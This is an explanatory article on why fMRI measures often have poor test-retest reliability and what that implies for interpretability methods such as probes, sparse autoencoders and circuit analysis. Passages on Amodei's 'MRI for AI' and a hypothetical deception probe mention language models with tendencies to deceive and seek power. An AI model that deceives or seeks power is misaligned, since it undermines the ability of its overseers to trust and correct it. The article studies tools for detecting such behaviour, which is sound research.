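# What fMRI's reliability problems suggest for reading neural network internals

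## How brain scans and network activations are read

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers neural activity from changes in blood oxygenation. Since the early 1990s, neuroscientists and psychologists have used it to find which parts of the human brain respond when people see, move, remember or calculate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, record the numbers an artificial neural network computes internally and try to work out how those numbers produce its behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) treats the two fields as sharing one problem, how distributed neural mechanisms give rise to complex behaviour, and recommends that interpretability researchers take methods and warnings from neuroscience.

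Over about two decades, fMRI researchers learned that many of their measures give inconsistent results when repeated, that an analyst's choices can determine the result, and that selecting and testing on the same data inflates effects. Neural network researchers now report problems that look much the same. Whether they are the same depends on how each field gets from a brain or a network to a published finding.

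The comparison with brain scanning is also popular outside the research literature. Its best-known statement is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a model's flaws, including tendencies to deceive and seek power, and would "bet strongly" on the field reaching that point within five to ten years. The following month, AI Frontiers' commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) replied that MRI can detect blood flow and the brain areas that go with certain tasks but cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. This is true of MRI, but it is a weaker objection to work on neural networks, because researchers can read every unit in a network.

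### From neural activity to a brain map

Neurons use more energy when they are active, and local blood flow increases to supply it. According to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, blood flow rises by 30–50% while oxygen consumption rises by only 10–15%. The extra oxygenated blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which distorts the magnetic field around it, so the scanner's signal rises. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity, takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, and typically changes by less than 1%.

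At each time point, the scanner reports one value per voxel, a small volume element of the image. A conventional voxel measures 2–4 mm along each side, and *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives the density of human cortex as roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A voxel full of cortex therefore pools roughly 400,000 to 3.2 million neurons. Blood vessels blur the picture further. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) reports that the response to a small stimulus spreads over about 3.5 mm in primary visual cortex.

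Researchers settled much of the question of how well the BOLD signal follows neural activity by studying the visual system, where earlier recordings in animals had shown what the neurons do. In a brain area that responds to motion, the signal rose linearly as the motion became more coherent, as did the firing rates others had measured in monkeys. The signal also adds up over time. Himmelberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding the response to a six-second stimulus to a time-shifted copy of itself predicted the response to a twelve-second stimulus.

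In other studies, the BOLD signal diverged from neuronal firing or metabolism. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, describes cases where neurons stopped firing but the blood response continued undiminished, because the area was still receiving and processing input. Logothetis concludes that the signal may fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition, and that better scanners are unlikely to fix this because the limitation lies in the brain's own circuitry. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption alongside BOLD in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. During a calculation task, blood flow and oxygen use rose on average across the regions where BOLD rose, as the textbook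 account predicts, but barely changed in regions where BOLD fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* found that glucose use rose in parts of the prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex where the BOLD signal stayed flat or dropped.

Researchers clean fMRI images before analyzing them, a step called preprocessing. Small head movements shift brain tissue between voxels and disturb the magnetic field. Breathing changes the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the whole brain and can mimic a response to the task. The signal can vanish near the sinuses and ear canals. Software realigns the images, corrects distortions and filters out heart and breathing rhythms, but Koc and colleagues note that movement is rarely corrected completely.

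The analyst then needs a comparison, since a brain is never idle. In a simple block design, a volunteer taps their fingers for 30 seconds, rests for 30 seconds, and repeats the cycle. For each voxel separately, the analyst fits a regression known as the general linear model:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the voxel's signal over time. X contains the signal expected from each condition, given the slow blood response, as well as nuisance variables such as head movement. The weights β measure how much each condition contributes, and ε is the unexplained remainder. A contrast is a difference between weights, such as β for tapping minus β for rest, and a t-test compares that difference with its estimated error.

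The meaning of a contrast depends on the control condition. Tapping minus rest captures everything tapping involves, including feeling the fingers touch and keeping time. Epp and colleagues compared their calculation task once with a control task and once with rest, and the comparison with rest gave larger signal changes.

The analyst repeats the test in every voxel (about 150,000 in a typical brain, according to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*) to produce a statistical map. The coloured patches in published brain images are the voxels that pass a threshold. Alternatively, the analyst averages the contrast over a region of interest, a set of voxels treated as one measure, to get a single number per person. Researchers who want to relate brains to symptoms or abilities mostly need these per-person numbers, many of which have low reliability.

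### From an input to a probe, a feature or a circuit

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. The intermediate values are called activations. Researchers record them by saving numbers that the computer already calculates when it runs the model.

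Network activations are hard to interpret one artificial neuron at a time because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as each concept is active only rarely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods researchers use instead, three of which recur throughout the comparison with fMRI.

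A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. For example, to predict whether a film review is favourable, a researcher labels a few hundred reviews, records the activations x at one layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for favourable reviews and low for others. If the probe also works on reviews it has not seen, the layer carries information about sentiment, and w gives a direction for it. As with an fMRI contrast, the researcher has to choose the concept beforehand. A successful probe also shows only a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output.

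**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form, with an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The list f(x) is much longer than x, and nearly all of its entries should be zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, or feature, and the matching entry of f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input. The reconstruction x̂ should come close to x. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

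L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries of f(x), so it rewards using few features, and the analyst sets its relative weight, λ. As *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) points out, this penalty also weakens the features that ought to be active. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), for instance, used a dictionary eight times as long as the activation vector and kept 64 features active at once. It also trained three to five SAEs per condition from different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, because the dictionary may depend on them.

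Features have no names when training ends. A person or another AI model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. The dictionary of features only approximates the model's activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features in the dictionary also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data had one.

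**Circuits.** Probes and SAEs describe what is in the activations, but a researcher has to intervene to learn what the network uses. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" while replacing one component's activation with the saved Italian value. If the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

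A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. To find one, researchers pick a task and a set of prompts, draw the network as a graph, patch its nodes or connections in turn, and keep those that matter. They then propose a role for each part and test it. The main check is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour when researchers suppress everything else. They also check whether the circuit includes unnecessary parts or omits important ones. Amodei describes a circuit that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

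### What a researcher can do with a network

Sharkey and colleagues write that artificial networks allow a level of access and control that is impossible in biological systems. The practical differences from fMRI are these:

| | Brain in a scanner | Network whose weights the researcher holds |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Blood oxygenation, pooled over huge numbers of neurons | Every activation, directly |
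| Measurement noise | Movement, breathing, heartbeat, scanner | None beyond tiny rounding differences |
| Repeating the measurement | The person has moved, tired or learned in the meantime | The same input and frozen weights give the same activations |
| Changing a component | fMRI only observes; stimulation is a separate and coarser tool | Any activation or weight, and the researcher can undo the change |
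| Comparison system | No matching brain that lacks the structure sought | The same architecture with random weights, at little cost |

Anthropic amplified a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. An fMRI study cannot test a highlighted region of a brain map in this way, because fMRI only measures activity.

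Still, recording activations exactly does not make their interpretation exact. Rerunning a frozen network on one prompt returns the same activations every time, but drawing new prompts, retraining the SAE from another seed or picking another patching method changes the measurement and may change the findings. Intervention also has limits. *Trading places*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, points out that a complete account of a circuit can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that an intervention sometimes ties a function to the wrong part of a network. The advantages in the right-hand column of the table apply only to people who have the weights, not to outsiders who study a company's closed model through its answers.

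### When a lesson carries over

A failure of fMRI carries over to neural networks only if its cause is also present there, even when the symptoms look similar. A remedy used in fMRI will work for networks only if it acts on that shared cause.

Head movement distorts fMRI data but has no counterpart in a frozen network, so neuroimaging's methods for realigning images have no use there. The problem of running many tests does carry over. An analyst who checks 150,000 voxels against a task will find some that match by chance, and so will an analyst who checks a million SAE features against a label. Statistical corrections for multiple tests depend on the number of tests, not their subject, so they apply to both.

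The indirectness of the BOLD signal is harder to apply to neural networks, because it comes from the loose link between neural activity and blood flow, which networks don't have. But networks have a different gap, between a feature's label and the computation the network performs, and it can mislead readers of an interpretability paper just as badly. Calibrating blood flow, as Epp and colleagues recommend for brains, does not close this gap, but patching the feature and observing the output might.

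*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a well-known false positive in fMRI, distinguishes four problems with interpretability findings. Estimation error makes results vary with the seed, data or settings. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Researchers can also answer a different question from the one they claim to answer, for example by taking a successful probe as proof that the network computes the property. The fourth problem, which the paper calls the deepest, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, but it gives a researcher no way to choose between two circuits that account equally well for every prompt and intervention tried so far.

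## What test-retest reliability means and how task fMRI scores

The most direct way to learn how much chance affects a brain measure is to scan the same people twice. Suppose 45 volunteers match pictures of faces in a scanner, and the analyst computes how much more each person's amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, responds to faces than to geometric shapes. The volunteers repeat the task a few months later. The measure is reliable if the people who scored high the first time score high again. If the ranking has been reshuffled, we can learn little about a person from a single score.

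### The intraclass correlation

Researchers usually express test-retest reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which comes in several versions. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, used the version called ICC(3,1):

ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1) × EMS)

Here k is the number of sessions. BMS, the between-subjects mean square, reflects how much people's averages across sessions differ. EMS, the error mean square, is the scatter left after removing each person's average and each session's average. Averaging two noisy scores leaves some noise, so BMS also contains some error, which the subtraction in the numerator removes.

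With two sessions, a BMS of 2.0 and an EMS of 0.86, the result is:

(2.0 − 0.86) / (2.0 + 0.86) = 1.14 / 2.86 = 0.40

We can also read these numbers as shares of variance. With two sessions, (BMS − EMS)/2 estimates the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, which is 0.57 here. The error variance of a single score is 0.86, so lasting differences account for 0.57 of a total of 1.43, or 40%. The other 60% of the variance in one session's scores is noise that will not repeat in the next session.

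Elliott and colleagues follow a convention that rates an ICC below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.60 as fair, 0.60 to 0.75 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. They cite 0.80 as the usual minimum for clinical use and 0.90 for interpreting one individual's score. An ICC can also be negative when the error in a sample exceeds the differences between people.

ICC(3,1) stays the same when everyone's score shifts by the same amount, for example if the volunteers grow used to the faces and every response drops equally. This makes it suitable for tasks that people do more than once. It falls when the gaps between people stretch or shrink. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, give the example of five scores, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, that triple at the second measurement. The ordinary correlation is 1.0, but ICC(3,1)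 is 0.60. A stricter version, ICC(2,1), also falls when everyone's score shifts by the same amount. Because papers may use different versions, their coefficients are only roughly comparable.

A frozen neural network run twice on the same prompts has an EMS of zero and an ICC of 1, so the ICC is informative only when the researcher changes the seed, the prompts or something else between measurements. The researcher also has to decide whether features, prompts or whole models take the place of the volunteers.

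### What low reliability does to a correlation

Most researchers who want one number per person plan to relate it to something else, such as anxiety or memory. Noise in the brain measure has nothing to do with anxiety, so it adds variation without adding any relationship, and the correlation shrinks. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, gives the size of the loss:

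observed r = true r × √(ICC of one measure × ICC of the other)

A brain measure might have a true correlation with anxiety of 0.3, which Elliott and colleagues describe as equal to the largest replicated association between brain and behaviour. If the brain measure has an ICC of 0.397 and the anxiety questionnaire has an ICC of 0.8, the researcher can expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √(0.397 × 0.8), or about 0.17. The brain measure would then appear to explain 3% of the variation in anxiety instead of 9%.

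Weaker correlations take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 85 people, and a correlation of 0.17 requires about 270. Elliott and colleagues assume that the questionnaire is perfectly reliable, which lowers the number required, but still calculate that a study needs more than 214 people. The median fMRI study at the time had 28.5.

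Researchers can also run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation they would have seen without noise. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) did this for tests of self-control in *The reliability paradox*. Two measures of people's ability to hold back a response had an observed correlation of 0.52, which rose to 0.90 after correction. For two other tests, the correction raised a statistically non-significant correlation of 0.14 to 0.25. They present the corrected values only as illustrations, because each one depends on reliabilities that are themselves estimates. The correction may reveal that two traits go together in a population, but it doesn't make an individual score less noisy, so it wouldn't help a doctor interpret one patient's scan.

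### Ninety experiments and two new retests

Elliott and colleagues searched for every article published up to April 2019 that reported ICCs for brain activation during a task. They found 56, with 1,146 ICCs from 90 substudies, each with its own combination of sample, task and retest interval. The abstract lists 1,008 participants and the body lists 1,088, an unexplained difference that is too small to matter for the conclusions.

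In 77 of the substudies, researchers reported every ICC they calculated. The average was 0.397, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.330 to 0.460. Of these values, 56% were in the poor range and 24% were in the fair range. In the other 13 substudies, researchers reported only the ICCs that passed some threshold, which raised the average to 0.705 and made the reliability of task fMRI look good rather than poor.

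This was lower than earlier estimates. *Neural responses to children's faces* cites a review by Bennett and Miller that found an average reliability of 0.50, and suggests that the figure was high partly because some of the reviewed studies involved very basic processes such as movement.

Elliott and colleagues also looked for conditions that make fMRI more reliable. They found that regions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had ICCs about 0.26 higher than deeper structures. They found no clear effect of the type of task, its length or the time between scans. However, the median substudy had only 17 participants, and at that size an ICC of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so they could easily have missed a real difference between tasks.

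To address the objection that many of these studies used old scanners and outdated software, Elliott and colleagues analysed two recent datasets, after posting their analysis plan online. The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, and the Dunedin Study, which has followed people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. Some participants in each had completed the full set of scans twice. For every task, the researchers named in advance the region it was meant to activate.

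| | Human Connectome Project | Dunedin Study |
|---|---|---|
| People who returned for a second scan | 45 | 20 |
| Average interval | 140 days | 79 days |
| Tasks | 7 | 4 |
| Average ICC, target regions | 0.251 | 0.309 |
| Average ICC, other regions | 0.239 | 0.193 |
| ICC, average thickness of the cortex | 0.953 | 0.939 |
| ICC, total surface area of the cortex | 0.999 | 0.996 |

All 11 tasks activated their target regions in the group average, so the tasks had worked. But the ICCs in those regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485, and a language task had the highest. The target regions were not significantly more reliable than regions chosen for other tasks. Drawing each region around the peak of the group's activation raised the ICCs slightly, to averages of 0.381 and 0.325.

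The last two rows of the table narrow down the cause. The same people, in the same scanners, gave almost identical anatomical measurements months apart, so neither the scanners nor the software that lines up the images can account for the low scores. Elliott and colleagues add that the BOLD signal itself can give reliable measures when researchers use long scans to study how regions fluctuate together. They attribute the low scores to comparing individuals with tasks that were designed to study the average brain.

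Reliability is much lower in children. *Reliability and Stability Challenges in ABCD Task fMRI Data* (Kennedy, Harms and colleagues, 2021) reports results from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows about 12,000 American children. Depending on the task, between 7,730 and 8,737 children had usable first scans. In the regions these tasks normally activate, the average ICC was 0.078 between two runs in the same session and 0.054 between sessions two years apart.

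Two years of growing up can therefore explain little of the low reliability, since reliability was already low between runs a few minutes apart. Head movement explains some of it. The quarter of children who moved least had average ICCs three times as high as the quarter who moved most, though still poor. Each run also lasted only about five minutes, so these figures probably understate how reliable the same tasks could be with calm adults and longer scans.

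### Why a dependable group effect can fail to rank people

It may seem odd that a task can activate a region in study after study and still be useless for comparing people. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, and it follows from how the two kinds of research treat differences between people. An experimenter who wants to show that faces activate the amygdala divides the average effect by its standard error:

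t = average effect / (standard deviation across people / √number of people)

Differences between people increase the standard deviation, so they weaken the result. The same differences raise the ICC, where they are what the researcher hopes to find. The invented figures below are for 20 people with an average effect of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.86. Only the variance of lasting differences between people changes from row to row.

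| Variance of lasting differences | ICC | t for the group effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 0.57 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.6 |

As people become more alike, the group effect gets stronger but the ICC falls. Experimental psychologists spent decades choosing tasks with strong, repeatable group effects, which tended to be tasks on which people hardly differ. Many fMRI tasks come from that tradition.

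Hedge and colleagues tested the idea on seven well-known tasks, without a scanner. Students did the tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters and slow down when the word spells a different colour. Every laboratory that tried to reproduce this effect in an earlier project had succeeded. Its ICC was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another, respectable but short of the clinical standard. In another task, people look at a large letter built from small ones and respond faster to the large letter. That effect was strong and about the same size in every session, but its ICC was 0. The students' answers to a questionnaire about impulsive behaviour had ICCs of 0.70 to 0.91, so the students were not simply inconsistent.

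Subtraction makes matters worse. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. In the first group, reaction times in the two conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them, which is the score researchers actually use, had an ICC of 0.40. The measurement error was smaller for the difference (15 milliseconds, against 24 and 32). But a person who is quick in one condition is usually quick in the other, so subtracting removes most of what distinguishes people. When both conditions have the same variance and the same reliability ρ, and correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their difference is:

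(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two conditions each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, their difference score has a reliability of 0.40. If they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference score drops to 0.25.

An fMRI contrast is a difference score, so it has the same weakness. Analysts can reduce this weakness by choosing a looser comparison. Demidenko and colleagues studied a task in which a cue signals that volunteers can win money. The typical ICC was 0.17 lower when they compared the cue for a large win with a neutral cue than when they compared it with the unmodelled stretches of the scan. But the looser comparison also picks up the response to seeing any cue, so it is a less specific measure of the response to reward.

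The paradox appears in fMRI scans. *The characteristics and reproducibility of motor speech functional neuroimaging in healthy controls* (2024) reports no significant change in the group's average activation between two sessions of speaking, but the ICCs for individual regions ranged from 0.002 to 0.499.

A strong group effect does not make a measure unreliable. In the ABCD data, regions with stronger activation tended to have higher ICCs, with a correlation of 0.53. Hedge and colleagues also accept that a task could have both a large average effect and large, stable differences between people, but they argue that researchers have to measure those differences because they can't infer them from the average effect.

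This argument doesn't depend on blood flow or brains, so it also applies to neural networks. Suppose a probe for deception gives clearly higher scores to deceptive prompts than to honest ones in each of ten versions of a language model. The average effect is dependable, but the probe may still be unable to show which version is the most deceptive, because the versions may differ by less than the scores change when the researcher draws new prompts. To find out, the researcher would need to score all ten versions again with new prompts and check whether the differences hold.

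### Connections between regions

Many fMRI researchers study functional connectivity, the degree to which the signals in two regions rise and fall together, usually while a person lies in the scanner doing nothing. *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity* (Noble, Scheinost and Constable, 2019) was the first meta-analysis of how reliable single connections are. The average ICC across 25 fMRI studies was 0.29, according to *Test-retest reliability of MEG functional brain connectivity related to language production* (2025), which found similarly modest reliability in magnetic recordings of the brain. A single connection is therefore, on average, even less reliable than a region's response to a task, even though measuring it usually involves no task and no subtraction.

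Connectivity is also more reliable for group averages than for individuals. *The YOUth cohort study* averaged everyone's connections in each of two sessions, and the two maps correlated at 0.95, so the same connections were strong both times. Differences between people were less consistent, with an average ICC of 0.36 and a range of −0.41 to 0.85 across single connections. Averaging the connections within a network narrowed the range to 0.38 to 0.61.

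Noble and colleagues thought reliability could be improved but warned researchers not to pursue it at the expense of validity. For example, a person who fidgets in every session produces a consistent pattern that has little to do with how their brain is connected.

### The dispute over what to measure

News coverage of the 2020 meta-analysis went well beyond its findings, and one outlet ran a headline saying that every brain activity study was wrong. Kragel, Han and colleagues replied to the paper itself in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*. They argued that small samples, the choice of tasks and outdated region-of-interest measures had made fMRI look less reliable than it is.

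Kragel and colleagues proposed using a multivariate measure instead of a region's average, which weights every voxel equally. In a multivariate measure, an algorithm learns a separate weight for each voxel from data, for instance by predicting how much pain people say they feel. They pointed to eight studies of pain and one of emotional images with more than 300 participants, in which such measures had short-term ICCs above 0.75. They added that some medical uses of brain measures don't depend on stable differences between people, such as tracking a patient's pain, where the measure should change when the pain does.

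Elliott and colleagues agreed that no single number describes all of task fMRI, and had said so in their original paper, but they did not accept that region averages were outdated. About half of the ICCs in their meta-analysis came from the previous five years, and the largest brain-imaging projects still include tasks designed to activate particular regions. They also objected that some of the evidence against them did not concern test-retest reliability. An algorithm that can tell from new people's scans whether they are looking at faces or shapes has found a dependable group effect, but a task with such an effect can still have a poor ICC.

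Kragel and colleagues also offered COVID-19 tests as an example of a diagnostic measure that doesn't need high test-retest reliability. Elliott and colleagues replied that the tests do need it over the right period, because an infected person should keep testing positive until the infection clears. This seems right, and it means that an ICC is only informative if the time between measurements suits what is being measured, such as months for a lasting trait and minutes or hours for a passing state.

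Pain studies support multivariate measures less strongly than they appear to. Kennedy and colleagues note that the highest task average in the 2020 meta-analysis, 0.87, also came from a pain task. People may differ a lot, and consistently, in their responses to pain, whichever measure researchers use. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports an average ICC of 0.33, in line with the meta-analysis, but rejects the idea that region averages can never be reliable and argues for improving them case by case.

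The 0.397 figure is an average for one family of measures that vary widely in reliability, so Kragel and colleagues are right that it is not a property of fMRI. That variation is also why Elliott and colleagues want researchers to report the reliability of their own measure in every study of individual differences, since a good ICC for pain is no evidence that a memory task is reliable.

### Estimates since 2024

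Recent work with region and voxel averages has not found higher reliability. Demidenko and colleagues analysed the money-reward task in 240 ways, in three samples of 60, 81 and 119 young people. The median ICC was between 0.11 and 0.18 for two runs in one session and between 0.15 and 0.21 for sessions more than a year apart. The most favourable analysis reached only 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the sample. *The Philadelphia Theta Burst Project*, a brain-stimulation dataset, reports an ICC of 0.41 for the difference in prefrontal activity between rearranging items in memory and holding them.

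Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the most substantial challenge to these low figures in *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*. They scanned 27 people doing the Stroop task in two rounds of three sessions, with the rounds typically about seven months apart. A person's response varies enormously from one trial to the next. The usual method averages the trials and then computes an ICC, so any trial noise that remains after averaging lowers the ICC. Freund and colleagues instead fitted a hierarchical model, which separately estimates the variation between trials, rounds and people.

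By the usual method, only 3 of 400 cortical regions had a reliability above 0.7. In the hierarchical model, the most likely value was above 0.7 in 186 regions. But trial noise was so high that much lower values remained plausible, and reliability was above zero with 95% certainty in only 39 regions. Multivariate measures raised that number to 80. In one left prefrontal region, among those where the multivariate measure did best, the usual ICC for the region average was 0.29. The hierarchical model's most likely value was 0.88, with a lower bound of −0.55, and the multivariate measure raised the lower bound to 0.47.

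These high values describe how stable people's responses would be without trial noise. They are good evidence that people's brains differ in lasting ways during the Stroop task, which the low ICCs had put in doubt. But a score from an ordinary scanning session still contains the noise, so the usual ICC is the better guide to how far a researcher can trust that score.

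## Whether the same features return when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

Running the same input through a frozen network again, the obvious counterpart to a second brain scan, reveals very little. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models on the same prompts while changing the numerical precision and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), both of which affect how the hardware rounds numbers. At 32-bit precision, changing the batch size left nearly all prompt activations in two of the models identical to the last bit. In a common 16-bit format, it changed activations by about 1% or less. Khatri also trained probes under one configuration and applied them under others, and only 0.076% of their classifications on prompts changed.

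Rounding matters more once a model starts generating text. In the 16-bit format, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the runs to diverge by the 20th token. The probes were then applied to different text, and 12.9% of their classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens still matched. With a fixed input, then, a network has almost nothing like scanner noise. But the decomposition, the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the network's activations, can change.

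### What can be repeated

A researcher can repeat an SAE analysis in several ways, each of which answers a different question:

| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's seed | Model, text, SAE settings | Do the features depend on arbitrary starting values? |
| The SAE's training text | Model, SAE settings | Do the features reflect the model or the sample of text? |
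| The dictionary size | Model, text | Is there a natural set of features, or does the analyst decide how finely to divide them? |
| The model's own seed | Architecture, training data | Would another network trained the same way have the same features? |

Retraining an SAE with a new seed is most like scanning the same person twice, because the model under study stays the same. Retraining the model itself is more like scanning someone else. Most of the evidence comes from changing the SAE's seed, and the main studies trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a shared order probably makes features easier to match, so these studies may overstate how many features would return if the order changed too.

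There is less evidence on how the choice of training text affects which features return. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two SAEs for the same small model, trained on different text collections, and found both similarities and differences. But one SAE was also trained on 82 times as much text and kept half as many features active, so the choice of text alone may not explain the differences.

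### Deciding whether two features match

Features come out of training in an arbitrary order, so feature 12 in one SAE has no connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers usually pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions in the two dictionaries, a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In many-to-one matching, each feature in the first SAE is paired with the most similar feature in the second, even if that feature is already paired with another. In one-to-one matching, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no feature appears twice. This prevents one feature from being matched to several others, but it takes more computation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got almost the same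 set of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Two directions at that angle are much closer than chance would make them, though they are not identical. The small language model GPT-2 has activation vectors with 768 dimensions. In a space of that size, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a cosine of only about 0.14. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, no pair reached 0.7.

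The threshold does not suit every model, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine similarity to separate features that carry new information from features that duplicate existing ones, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2. A percentage of matched features is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

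Features can also be compared by when they are active, and this can give a different answer from comparing their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that two features can point in the same direction and never be active together, or be active on exactly the same inputs and point in perpendicular directions. Either can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained, the two comparisons mostly agreed. Stable features and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

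Two features that respond to the same text may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. The second figure would help anyone who plans to change a model's behaviour by editing its features.

### How many features return

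Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Each feature in an SAE has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

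They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the data better than one that fell to zero.

Many of these "orphan" features had sensible explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.865. The closest available feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret and still be missing from another training run. On average, though, features shared by more SAEs had better explanations.

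Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs that kept more features active, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty (ReLU SAEs) also had more overlap than those that keep only the k largest entries (TopK SAEs). This helps reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues, who found matches for 94% of features between ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2.

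Comparing two SAEs cannot distinguish a feature that returns in half of all training runs from one that happened to appear once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and calculated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

p̂ = number of other SAEs containing a match / 95

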